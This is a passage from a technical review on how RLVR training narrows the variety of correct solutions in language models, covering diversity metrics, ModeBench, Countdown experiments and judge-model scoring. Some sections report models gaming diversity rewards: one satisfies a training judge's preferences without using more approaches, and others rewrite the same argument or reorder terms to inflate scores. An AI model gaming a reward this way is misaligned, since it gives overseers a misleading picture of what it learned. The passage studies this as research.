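The clearest gains came on tasks that the model could solve by combining steps it had already practised. In Countdown, solving three-number puzzles helps with four-number ones, so a model can reach a rare solution by learning to solve easier problems first. But a model that doesn't know the answer to a factual question usually can't work it out from easier questions.

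Familiarity with the task doesn't by itself determine whether the base model overtakes the trained one. On competition mathematics, Cheng and colleagues' 32B model stayed ahead of its base model at every k tested, and AceReason did so on Yang's problems up to k = 128. With 8,192 samples per problem, however, Wu and colleagues found AceReason level with its base model on AIME and slightly behind on olympiad problems, at 95.7% against 96.0%. Both trained models started from larger base models than ProRL and DeepScaleR did. No experiment has yet varied model size, familiarity with the task and length of training separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

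## How is the number of different correct solutions counted?

The comparisons in the last two sections counted solved problems. If a model could find five different correct solutions to a problem before training and finds only one of them afterward, the problem still counts as solved, so detecting the loss requires counting solutions. The count depends on how many samples the evaluator draws, which samples the evaluator includes, and the rule for treating two solutions as the same.

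### What a count depends on

An evaluator can include every sample or only the correct ones. Including every sample also counts the variety of a model's mistakes. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, show this with *entropy*, a standard measure of how unpredictable an output is. For a problem with success rate p, the entropy of the model's answer Y is

$$H(Y)=h(p)+p\,H(Y\mid\text{correct})+(1-p)\,H(Y\mid\text{wrong})$$

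where h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be right. The total can fall because the model makes fewer kinds of mistakes, which is good, or because it uses fewer correct solutions. In all 12 of their comparisons, token choices were less predictable in wrong samples than in correct ones. A measure that includes every sample can therefore make an error-prone model look inventive.

The rule matters just as much. Model B's three ways of making 24 from 1, 2, 3 and 4 all end with a multiplication, so a rule that compared only the last operation would count them as one solution. (Rules for equations and for written strategies raise difficulties of their own, which later sections cover.)

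Drawing more samples can't reduce the number of different solutions found, so three solutions from eight samples and five from a hundred aren't comparable. But the extra samples may just repeat a solution already found. For example, the numbers 2, 2, 4 and 6 make 24 in five different ways under the rule that Fang and colleagues use. Their search method, which they designed to find varied solutions, still gave 6×4+2−2 in all 16 of its answers.

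### Distinct@K and PCMD

*Distinct@K* is the expected number of different solution classes among K samples. Let P be the success rate on a problem and $q_c$ the share of correct samples that belong to class c. Each sample has probability $Pq_c$ of being a correct solution in that class, so

$$\text{distinct@}K=\sum_c\left[1-(1-Pq_c)^K\right]$$

Each term is the pass@K formula applied to a single class. If a problem has only one class, distinct@K equals pass@K.

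*Pairwise correct-mode diversity* (PCMD) is the probability that two correct samples belong to different classes:

$$\text{PCMD}=1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

The Gini–Simpson index, an old measure of diversity, is 0 if every correct sample uses the same solution and 1 − 1/m if the model uses m solutions equally often. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) proposed using it for language models because distinct@K also rises when a model becomes more accurate.

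Suppose a problem has two solutions and training changes the model as follows.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate P | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Shares of the two solutions among correct samples | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Chance of each solution per sample | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.81 and 0.09 |
| Pass@8 | 0.57 | almost 1 |
| Distinct@8 | 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.67 | 1.00 + 0.53 = 1.53 |
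| PCMD | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Distinct@8 more than doubles, although the model now relies heavily on one solution. If training had raised the success rate to 0.9 and left the shares equal, distinct@8 would have reached 1.98. The higher accuracy therefore added 1.31, and the uneven shares reduced the total by 0.45. To count only solutions beyond the first, we can subtract pass@8, but this doesn't remove the effect of accuracy, because the difference still rises from 0.10 to 0.53.

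Conversely, PCMD doesn't account for how often the model is correct. After training, the less common solution's share of correct samples fell from half to a tenth, but its chance of appearing in any one sample rose from 5% to 9%. Someone who wants both solutions and has a checker will therefore find them sooner with the trained model, even though its PCMD is much lower.

The two measures also moved in opposite directions when d'Aliberti and colleagues turned off explicit reasoning in Grok 4.3. Its distinct@8 fell from 1.70 to 1.50, while its PCMD rose from 0.15 to 0.36. The model solved fewer problems, but its correct solutions were more varied.

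Evaluators can estimate both measures by counting groups of samples, as they do for pass@k. If $n_c$ of the $n_+$ correct samples belong to class c, the estimate of PCMD is

$$\widehat{\text{PCMD}}=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{n_+(n_+-1)}$$

With eight correct samples, six in one class and two in another, this gives 0.43. Putting the observed shares directly into the definition gives 0.375. Estimates made that way are too low on average because they include pairs of a sample with itself.

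### What training does to the shares

D'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, released in October 2026, to measure these quantities without a human or a language model as judge. Its checkers return whether an answer is correct and which class it belongs to. The benchmark has five families of tasks, each with five levels of difficulty.

| Family | Task | Two answers are the same if they have | Known solutions per test problem at Level 1 |
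|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Complete a colouring in which no connected points share a colour | the same colours at every point | 4 to 12 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | the same calculation, ignoring the order within sums and products | 2 to 8 |
| Python factors | Write a function that returns a factor of each of four numbers | the same four outputs | 16 to 1,512 |
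| MathIR | Solve an equation by choosing steps from a menu | the same sequence of equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet nutritional limits | the same set of ingredients | 8 to 40 |

One graph-colouring problem has six points and three colours. Three points are already coloured, and the model has to colour the others. Four colourings are correct, and the checker gives each its own label.

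d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each family with three RLVR methods, five times per combination. PCMD was lower after training in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python tasks, the original model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and after one of the methods it did so on as few as 22. Across models of three sizes, the number of solutions found beyond the first fell by between 42% and 99%. In some cases distinct@8 rose anyway, because the gain in accuracy was larger than the loss of extra solutions, as in the worked example.

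PCMD would not fall under the idealised training described in the previous section, which multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor and so leaves their shares unchanged. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, explain why actual training behaves differently. Every correct answer earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour any particular division among them. But a common solution appears more often among the training samples, so it receives more reinforcement and becomes more common still. A solution with a 1% chance per sample appears in only 15% of groups of 16, so most updates give it no direct reinforcement. In their small simulation, GRPO started with several equally likely correct answers and still concentrated on an arbitrary one of them.

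d'Aliberti and colleagues countered this by storing one example of each solution the model found and continuing to train on all of them equally. Adding this *replay* to one RLVR method raised both average pass@8 and average PCMD at all three model sizes, so accuracy and variety don't have to be traded against each other.

The measured benefit of replay depends on which answers count as different. On the Python tasks, if the problem is to find a factor of 18, returning 3 and returning 6 count as different answers, although both come from 3×6. When d'Aliberti and colleagues counted such pairs as the same answer, the gain in distinct@8 from replay fell from 0.43 to 0.08 at Level 2 and from 0.42 to zero at Level 3.

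### How many solutions strong models find

Much larger models also give the same solutions repeatedly. GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight answers to each of 128 graph problems at Level 3. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Two answers to the same problem matched 95% of the time, compared with about 19% if the model had used all the known colourings equally often.

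Eight samples might be too few, so d'Aliberti and colleagues also drew 512 samples for each of 32 problems per family and level. The table shows the results for four families.

| Family | Average solutions found at Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Average known solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 2.53, 2.63 and 1.72 | about 6 at Level 1 |
| Python factors | 3.75, 1.44 and 1.34 | about 222, 336 and 355 |
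| MathIR | 1.91, 1.00 and 0.97 | at least 5 |
| PantryPlan | between 4.88 and 6.91 | 16 to 17 |

The last 256 of the 512 samples added 0.6 to 0.7 solutions per problem on PantryPlan and almost none on the harder MathIR levels. A solution missing from all 512 could still have a probability of up to about 0.6% per sample, but finding the remaining solutions by drawing more samples would be very slow at that rate.

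Some of the repetition came from the prompt. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed the solution hints from a set of MathIR problems, the number of different solutions among eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol rose by about 0.9 at both Level 2 and Level 3. Combining answers from two models also reduced repetition, because different models tend to favour different solutions. For all 21 pairs of models tested, four answers from each model together contained more distinct solutions than eight answers from a single model of the pair did on average.

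People seem to spread their answers more evenly across the correct solutions than models do. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave puzzles with three to eight solutions to people and, 100 times each, to three models. They scored the correct answers with *normalised entropy*, which is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if all the solutions are equally common. The human average was 0.82, compared with 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.45 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.29 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On puzzles that required making the number 24, the gap between people (0.68) and Gemini (0.63) was smaller.

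This comparison is between a crowd of people and repeated answers from one model. Each person might also favour one kind of solution, and the crowd would still look varied if their favourites differed. The result is therefore good evidence that replacing many people with one model would reduce variety, but weaker evidence that one person's solutions are more varied than a model's.

### Where the solutions go in Countdown

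In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (August 2026), Zhou and Li examined which parts of a solution become less varied with training. They used Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers, for which a program can list every solution. They counted solutions that differed only in the order or grouping of sums and products as one. A second, independently written program produced the same lists for all 500 puzzles they checked.

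Their main measure is *solution coverage*, the share of a puzzle's listed solutions that appear among 320 samples, averaged over puzzles. (In earlier sections, coverage meant the share of problems solved.) They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and also evaluated a public series of models trained with GRPO from the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-3B.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
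|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

In the PPO run, coverage more than tripled by step 50, then fell by 67% between steps 50 and 275. The final model still covered slightly more than the original one. Zhou and Li measure the decline from step 50 because fewer than 3% of the original model's answers were in a valid format, so its low coverage may be a poor measure of which solutions it could find.

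Like distinct@K, coverage depends on accuracy, because a model that stops solving a puzzle loses all of that puzzle's solutions at once. Zhou and Li therefore looked separately at the 58 puzzles that the PPO model solved at both steps. On these, pass@1 rose from 11.7% to 73.7%, while coverage fell by about half, from 56.4% to 28.6%. This is their strongest evidence of narrowing, because higher accuracy should have raised coverage. Coverage also fell by between 53% and 68% under six other ways of grouping the solutions, so the original grouping rule doesn't explain the drop.

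Zhou and Li then grouped the solutions into families by the first number and operation. For example, solutions that make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 can begin with "5 −", "7 ×", "4 ×" or "9 −". A family can disappear because the model no longer starts solutions that way or because it starts them but fails to finish. To tell which had happened, they gave the model an opening such as "Let me try: 4 \*" and had it complete the solution.

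At step 275, the model reached a correct solution in a chosen family 1.8% of the time on its own and 21.2% of the time when given the opening of such a solution. It had used 28 families regularly at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When given the opening, it could still complete solutions in these families 52.9% of the time, about as often as at step 50 (47.5%).

That conclusion is weaker for harder puzzles and rarer solutions. On puzzles with four numbers, the opening led to a correct solution in the chosen family only 4.9% of the time. In a broader set of 276 families that the model never used, the figure was 8.7%. Supplying an opening also solves part of the puzzle, since about 7% of the possible continuations reach the target.

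Zhou and Li emphasise that training reduced the probability of alternative solutions 16 times as much per token before the first operation as after it. That ratio is large partly because the opening, before the first operation, is short. Over whole solutions, the opening accounted for about three quarters of the reduction, so it was still where most of the variety was lost.

Zhou and Li fine-tuned a model on several listed solutions per puzzle, and it reached a coverage of 70.9% with a pass@1 of 33.3%. The final GRPO model had a higher pass@1, 42.9%, but a coverage of only 26.8%. As in Yang's comparison with worked solutions, the fine-tuned model had more information to learn from than the GRPO model.

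### When scores are missing or not comparable

PCMD is undefined for a problem with fewer than two correct samples, because there is no pair to compare. Scoring such a problem as zero would treat it like one where every correct sample repeats the same solution. Evaluators therefore average PCMD only over problems with at least two correct samples, and training can change which problems those are.

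Suppose a model solves only easy problems, with a PCMD of 0.6 on each. Training leaves its solutions to those problems unchanged and teaches it to solve an equal number of hard problems, each in only one way, so each has a PCMD of 0. The model's average PCMD falls from 0.6 to 0.3, although it has lost no solutions.

Many of the ModeBench comparisons are open to this objection, since d'Aliberti and colleagues usually averaged each model over its own set of problems. They also ran a stricter test on graph colouring and PantryPlan, where they drew 64 new samples per problem and kept only problems that had at least two correct answers both before and after training. In that test, one of the RLVR methods lowered PCMD in all 30 training runs, so changes in the set of problems can't explain the fall.

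Matching the number of correct answers is another way to make a fair comparison. *Noise Your Prompt* (2026) tested models on a puzzle that requires placing ten queens on a ten-by-ten board so that none attacks another. One model produced at least 18 valid boards in 97% of its batches of 20, and another did so in 68%. A raw count of different boards would have favoured the first model because it was more accurate. That model still found more different boards when the comparison was limited to batches with the same number of valid boards.

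PCMD also gives little weight to rare solutions. If a model uses one solution 90% of the time and a second 10% of the time, its PCMD is 0.18. If ten rare solutions split the other 10% equally, its PCMD is 0.19. Yet 300 correct samples would contain about two different solutions in the first case and more than ten in the second. For someone planning a long search, distinct@K at the intended number of samples is much more informative.

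Most real tasks have no complete list of solutions, so nobody can calculate what share of them a model finds. PCMD and distinct@K don't need the list, but they don't measure how many solutions a model misses. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) instead uses human solutions to programming problems as a reference. Its score uses the similarity between programs to estimate how many different algorithms a set contains. Human solutions scored 14.27 on average, while 50 samples from the most varied of 24 models scored 4.84. When prompts asked for different approaches and the comparison used equal numbers of human and model solutions, the best result was about 70% of human diversity. A human collection can also be incomplete, so a model might find an algorithm that nobody in it used.

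### When variety is worth having

Variety is useful when a solution may stop being available. d'Aliberti and colleagues took four correct answers to a problem and then withdrew an option, such as an ingredient or a colour. At least one answer remained valid more often for models trained with replay than for those trained without it, by 20 percentage points on graph colouring and 10 on PantryPlan. On MathIR, where replay had added little variety, the difference was only 0.1 points.

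Lochab and colleagues prove that using all correct solutions equally often gives the best protection against the worst possible loss of solutions. Suppose a model always answers correctly and a problem has four solutions. If the model uses them equally, losing any one leaves 75% of its answers valid. If it always uses the same one, losing it leaves none. But if the lost solution is picked at random, 75% remain valid on average in both cases. For a single answer, variety reduces the damage in the worst case without improving the average. It helps more when the user keeps several answers, because a varied set is more likely to include one that still works.

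Programs that use different algorithms may fail on different inputs, so engineers sometimes run several versions of a program to protect against faults. Jangra and Muresan mention this use and also worry that programmers who mostly see model-written code will learn fewer ways to solve problems.

More varied solutions don't necessarily make a correct one more likely. The method described in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) produced more varied sets of ten solutions to school word problems than ordinary sampling did, but it didn't increase the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

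One dependable method is enough for someone who needs a single valid answer, such as a workable delivery schedule, and doesn't expect the problem to change. d'Aliberti and colleagues also warn that an alternative can pass the checker but be riskier or more expensive, and PCMD counts it the same as a good one.

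## Do diversity scores detect different approaches or only different wording?

A program could sort the puzzle answers in the previous section into classes. Written solutions to mathematics problems are harder to sort because two solutions can look quite different and still follow the same plan. Many researchers therefore measure how much the texts differ and treat larger differences as a sign of different reasoning.

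### How the common scores work

The simplest scores count shared word sequences. *N-gram distance* collects every sequence of n neighbouring words in solutions A and B, written G(A) and G(B), and calculates

$$d(A,B)=1-\frac{|G(A)\cap G(B)|}{|G(A)\cup G(B)|}$$

With n = 2, "subtract 3 from both sides" and "take 3 from both sides" have a distance of 0.4, although they mean the same thing. "Subtract 3 from both roots" describes a different operation, but its distance from the first phrase is also 0.4. *Self-BLEU* compares each solution with all the others using BLEU, a machine-translation measure of how many of a text's word sequences appear in reference texts. Researchers subtract the average BLEU score from 1 to get a diversity score. Replacing words with synonyms can raise both the distance and this diversity score, even when the approach stays the same.

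For *embedding distance*, a separate model turns each solution into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. This measure handles synonyms better, but all solutions to one problem are about the same subject, and a change of style can affect the distance more than a change of method.

The *equation share* is the number of different equations in a set of solutions divided by the total number of equations. It rises when solutions do the same algebra with different intermediate steps. It also depends on the number of solutions: if every solution contains the same five equations, two solutions score 5/10 and eight score 5/40. Some researchers instead calculate the share of a solution's equations that appear in no other solution.

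Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, compare solutions step by step. A language model summarises each solution in three to five steps, and an embedding model converts every step into numbers. For each of the m steps in the shorter summary, the method finds the closest of the n steps in the longer one, then averages these distances:

$$D(A,B)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{1\le j\le n} d(a_i,b_j)$$

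The order of the steps doesn't affect the score, and a more detailed account of the same solution should score low. But averaging can hide a single decisive difference. If three steps match closely, at a distance of 0.05 each, and the fourth uses a different idea, at 0.45, the score is 0.15, the same as for four reworded steps at 0.15 each.

Ju and colleagues used several methods to pick the most different pair of solutions to each of 100 problems, and a judge model decided whether each pair used different strategies. It found different strategies in 53% of the pairs picked by the step-level score, compared with 40% for embeddings of the full text and 27% for random choice. Embeddings of whole summaries reached 48%, so much of the improvement over full-text embeddings may come from summarising the solutions first.

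### What counts as a different approach

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (June 2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues tested such scores against human judgments. They define two correct solutions as following different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way the solution sets up the problem, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
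- the viewpoint, such as treating a figure with coordinates or with classical geometry

The researchers chose 20 problems from the MATH training set and four pairs of model-written solutions to each, after removing solutions with faulty reasoning. They labelled half of the pairs as using the same approach. Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees then labelled the pairs without seeing the researchers' labels, two people to a pair.

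The two people agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80%, when they would have agreed on about half by guessing. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so even people with technical training often disagree about what counts as a different approach. The researchers settled the disputed pairs themselves.

### Shared text and paraphrase

N-gram and embedding distances overstated the difference between some approaches and understated it between others. In one example, two solutions analysed the discriminant of a quadratic but arranged the algebra differently. A third solution used another method with similar notation. Both scores rated the first and second solutions as more different than the second and third.

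Lee and colleagues identify two causes. The first is text that most correct solutions share, such as the restated problem, the usual setup and the final answer. For each word in a solution, they calculated what share of the correct solutions to that problem contained it, then averaged these shares. The median across problems was 61%. On problems with more overlap than that, both scores were much worse at distinguishing different approaches from identical ones, because little of the text showed the method.

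The second cause is paraphrase. The researchers had solutions rewritten without changing the approach, for example by replacing y = mx + b with mx − y + b = 0. These small changes made solutions with the same approach look further apart than original solutions with different approaches. Changing the whole layout as well added little to the distance.

### Can a score detect one more approach?

The next test used many more solutions, which a judge model, GPT-5.2, sorted by approach. It covered 469 MATH problems with at least three workable approaches. For each comparison, Lee and colleagues built two sets of four correct solutions, one with one more approach than the other, and checked whether a score ranked the set with more approaches higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

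All the scores distinguished one approach from two well, but they did much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four. This held for solutions from three base models and for problems from OlympiadBench, a harder benchmark.

Counting the pairs helps to explain the drop. Four solutions form six pairs.

| Comparison | Pairs with different approaches in the less varied set | In the more varied set |
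|---|---|---|
| One approach or two | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Two approaches or three | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Three approaches or four | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Suppose a change of approach adds 0.1 to the distance between two solutions. The average distance then rises by 0.067 in the first comparison but by only 0.017 in the other two, and differences in wording can easily outweigh a rise of 0.017. A score can therefore pass the easy test and still be useless for deciding which of two fairly varied models uses more approaches.

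The harder comparisons would be hard for any imperfect score, and mistakes in the judge's sorting would also make the scores look worse. But the scores were unreliable on single pairs too, where embedding distance was the weakest for all three models and the step-level score was no better than counting shared pairs of words.

### What training does to the number of approaches

Lee and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 base models on MATH problems for 100 steps, comparing ordinary GRPO with two methods that also reward diversity. DQO rewards groups of samples whose embeddings are far apart. DIVER gives each correct sample a bonus for differing from the others in its word sequences or equations.

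They measured the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct samples. Unlike distinct@K, this number can't rise just because accuracy does. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter model, with two judges counting the approaches.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Approaches, GPT-5.2 | Approaches, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 | 2.13 |
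| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| DQO | 26.5% | 63.9% | 1.85 | 1.77 |
| DIVER, word sequences | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.88 | 1.71 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than the base model by either judge's count. The differences between the training methods are too small to rank them. The equation version of DIVER ranked first among them with one judge and last with the other. Across three training runs with different random seeds, GRPO averaged 1.71 approaches and the other methods between 1.61 and 1.75, with standard deviations of about 0.1. The 7B model also used fewer approaches after training with every method.

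Pass@32 rose with GRPO while the number of approaches fell, so a higher pass@k doesn't necessarily mean greater diversity. However, the two columns cover different problems. The pass@32 column uses OlympiadBench, while the column for approaches uses 150 MATH problems that every 3B model solved in at least 16 of 64 samples. A model with a 25% success rate on a problem has a 99.99% chance of solving it within 32 attempts, so pass@32 on those 150 problems would have stayed almost exactly 1 however many approaches disappeared.

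Variety can still help when the attempts are deliberately spread among different approaches. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving models written plans. Spreading 16 solutions per problem over four plans instead of one raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's pass@16 from 81.7% to 86.2% and its majority-vote accuracy from 58.1% to 64.9%. The choice of problems favoured this method, because the researchers had selected ones with several plans that a small model could carry out. GPT-4o-mini gained 5.3 points in pass@16 with plans from GPT-5.2 but only 2.1 with its own.

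### Higher scores without more approaches

DIVER did keep up the scores it rewarded. To see where the gains came from, Lee and colleagues divided its word-sequence score into two parts:

$$\text{score}=\alpha\,\mu_{\text{same}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{different}}$$

Here α is the share of pairs that use the same approach, and each μ is the average distance between the two solutions in the corresponding kind of pair. Between steps 25 and 100, 81% of the increase came from greater distances between solutions with the same approach. The equation score also rose mainly because such solutions grew further apart, so the model was mostly learning to write the same argument in more ways.

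Lochab and colleagues' training method raised the average equation share among correct solutions from 0.182 to 0.215. They concluded that the model had recovered distinct lines of reasoning, but the same increase could come from different algebra within one approach.

Diversity scores that include wrong answers are even easier to misread. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) compares several training methods on small Qwen2.5 models, with eight samples per problem. The table shows some of its MATH-500 results for a 0.5-billion-parameter model. One of the methods, R1-Zero-Div, rewards unpredictability in successful samples.

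| Training | Pass@1 | Embedding diversity, all samples | Correct samples only | Equation share, all samples | Correct samples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 0.076 | 0.049 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| GRPO | 36.6% | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| DQO | 22.6% | 0.444 | 0.049 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| R1-Zero-Div | 7.6% | 0.187 | 0.089 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

DQO raised embedding diversity almost sixfold, but the gain disappears when only correct samples are counted. R1-Zero-Div has an almost perfect equation share even among correct samples, although it ruined the model's accuracy. On the same correct samples, a score based on word sequences fell from 0.48 to 0.33, so the two scores moved in opposite directions. The correct-only figures also cover different problems for each model, because a problem is included only if the model has at least two correct samples for it.

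Li and colleagues propose storing up to three varied correct solutions per problem from the base model and training on them again when they become less probable. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this gave a slightly higher average pass@8 than GRPO did (61.1% against 60.2%) and a higher equation share (0.43 against 0.40). But they chose the stored solutions by embedding distance, so the method may preserve different wordings more than different approaches.

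Ju and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model on three solutions to each of 100 problems, chosen with their step-level score. This raised pass@16 by an average of 2.8 points on three benchmarks, compared with training on one solution to each of 300 problems. Their evidence that the model's solutions became more varied is weaker, because it comes from Self-BLEU and the same step-level score they used to choose the training data. On MATH problems that the model usually solved, both scores were slightly lower than with single-solution training.

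### How reliable are judge models?

A judge model can compare the methods used in two solutions, which makes it more promising than a count of words or equations. GPT-5.2 matched the human reference labels of Lee and colleagues on 85% of the 80 pairs. It made only two errors on the 64 pairs where both people agreed, but matched the reference label on just 6 of the 16 disputed pairs, about what guessing would produce. Claude Sonnet 5 also reached 85% overall, with about seven errors on the clear pairs and 11 matches on the disputed ones. Both judges are useful for detecting clear differences but don't settle the borderline cases.

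The judge's groupings depend heavily on its instructions. In early trials, it often separated solutions that differed only in notation, formatting or an added check. In the final prompt, Lee and colleagues listed such differences and instructed the judge to ignore them, to merge groups when in doubt, and to review every pair of groups before answering. They developed the prompt on separate examples, so the 85% figure doesn't come from fitting the prompt to the test.

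In *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering*, Tran Ho Khanh, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a much looser rule. They adjusted a model's internal activations during sampling to make parallel answers differ more, then had GPT-4.1-mini count the unique responses. Their prompt counts two responses as different if they use different "solution steps", so two versions of the same method can count as different. They give no human labels to check the counts against.

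Some of those counts are hard to believe. With ordinary sampling on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced 3.37 unique responses at temperature 0.6 but 6.17 at 0.4. A lower temperature should make responses more alike, and the same judge's diversity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly changed (0.39 at temperature 0.6 and 0.42 at 0.4). A counting error seems more likely than a real jump. The new method's clearest advantages in the count come from comparisons with these unusually low figures. On the two larger benchmarks, its count was almost the same as that of ordinary sampling.

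Most of these responses were also wrong. At temperature 0.6, ordinary sampling solved one of the 30 AIME problems and the new method solved at most three, so the judge was mainly counting different incorrect approaches.

*LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) reports a GPT-4 diversity rating of 2.58 for its training method on AIME problems, compared with 2.04 for GRPO. The method trains the model to spread probability over several well-rewarded answers instead of concentrating on the best one. The paper does not compare the ratings with human judgments, so it is unclear whether a difference of half a point reflects different approaches or only a less repetitive style. The rating does measure something other than vocabulary, because a method called ClipCov had the second-highest score for varied word sequences but a rating of only 2.10, while FlowRL had less varied wording and a rating of 2.38.

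Two judges can also apply different standards within one project. Ju and colleagues compared pairs of solutions using a judge that they say they validated against human annotations. That judge found different strategies in 53% of the pairs chosen by the step-level score. But another judge had found that, for 58% of problems in the same collection, all the solutions followed essentially one strategy. By that standard, even perfect selection would produce a pair with different strategies for only about 42% of problems.

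The problems also limit how many approaches a diversity score can count. Lee and colleagues found at least three workable approaches for 0.7% of the problems in GSM8K, 33% in the MATH training set and 49% in OlympiadBench. A model that uses one approach throughout GSM8K may have no practical alternative.

### Using the judge as a reward

A judge that can identify different approaches can also be used to reward a model for using more of them. Lee and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-3B. During training, a cheaper judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, grouped the correct samples for each problem by approach, and each sample in a group of n earned a bonus of 1/√n. Eight correct samples with the same approach would earn a total bonus of 2.8, while two groups of four would earn 4. Lee and colleagues also tried two other formulas.

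| Training | Approaches, judge used in training | Approaches, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Judge reward, 1/√n | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Judge reward, smoothed 1/√n | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Judge reward, 1/n | 1.71 | 1.49 |

GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training, counted fewer approaches for all three versions than for ordinary GRPO. With the 1/√n reward, the number of approaches fell 18% from the base model by the training judge's count and 38% by GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the training judge before training and fewer afterwards. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to satisfy the training judge's particular preferences.

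The reversal supports that explanation, but the reward didn't work well even by the training judge's count. The best version used only 0.09 more approaches than GRPO, and the 1/√n version used slightly fewer. The experiment also covers only one small model, and a stronger judge or a different reward might do better. Anyone who tries this should evaluate the result with a judge not used in training. This adds little cost, since sorting up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems with GPT-5.2 cost about $7 per trained model.

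## What goes wrong when equations are compared as strings?

Comparing two answers as strings means checking whether their characters match, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as different. A checker that compares a model's answer with the reference answer this way rejects correct answers written in another form, which lowers pass@1 and pass@k. String matching also inflates measured diversity, because a program that uses it to compare correct answers with each other counts rewritten copies as new solutions.

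### Seven ways to write 63

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, provide a good example of the counting problem. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown puzzles with a bonus for samples whose embeddings differ from those of the other samples for the same puzzle. One puzzle asks for 63 from the numbers 54, 24, 21 and 3. They report that the trained model found seven distinct expressions:

1. 54 + (24 − 21) × 3
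2. (24 − 21) × 3 + 54
3. 54 − (21 − 24) × 3
4. (54/3) + 24 + 21
5. 24 + 54/3 + 21
6. 24 + 21 + 54/3
7. 21 + 24 + 54/3

All seven equal 63. The number of different solutions among them depends on the rule.

| Two expressions are the same if they have | Groups | Count |
|---|---|---|
| the same characters | each on its own | 7 |
| the same form after sorting and flattening sums and products | 1–2, 3, 4–7 | 3 |
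| the same formula when letters replace the numbers | 1–3, 4–7 | 2 |
| the same value | 1–7 | 1 |

Sorting puts the terms of a sum, or the factors of a product, in a fixed order. Flattening removes brackets that only group additions or multiplications, so that 24 + (21 + 18) becomes 24 + 21 + 18. Together, sorting and flattening merge expressions 1 and 2 into one form and the last four into another. Expression 3 stays separate because it subtracts a negative number where the first two add a positive one.

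If a, b, c and d stand for 54, 24, 21 and 3, the first three expressions all become a + (b − c)d, since subtracting (c − b)d is the same as adding (b − c)d. The last four become a/d + b + c. These two formulas are different, because when a = 5, b = 7, c = 2 and d = 3, the first gives 20 and the second about 10.7.

An expression's value shows whether it solves the puzzle. The number of distinct letter formulas shows how many different relationships between the numbers the model has found, which is usually what people mean by different solutions. Counting the sorted forms distinguishes the calculations a person would carry out, which matters if the rules forbid negative intermediate results. Counting the raw strings shows only how many different texts the model wrote.

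Li and colleagues acknowledge this by sorting the seven expressions into two strategies, one based on a difference and one on division, and describing the rest as structural variation. But they give no rule for when two solutions count as distinct in their summary figures. Compared with GRPO, their method raised the number of puzzles with at least two distinct correct solutions from 351 to 415, and the average number of distinct solutions on those puzzles from 2.3 to 3.5. If reordered sums count as distinct, a model could average 3.5 with only one formula per puzzle.

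String matching can greatly inflate measured diversity. The terms of the formula a/d + b + c can be written in six orders, even without extra brackets. If a model's correct samples all use this formula with the terms in random order, eight of them will contain an average of 4.6 different strings. The model's PCMD, the probability that two correct samples belong to different classes, would be 0.83 by string matching and 0 by the letter rule. Like the diversity rewards in the previous section, the training bonus may even encourage such rewriting.

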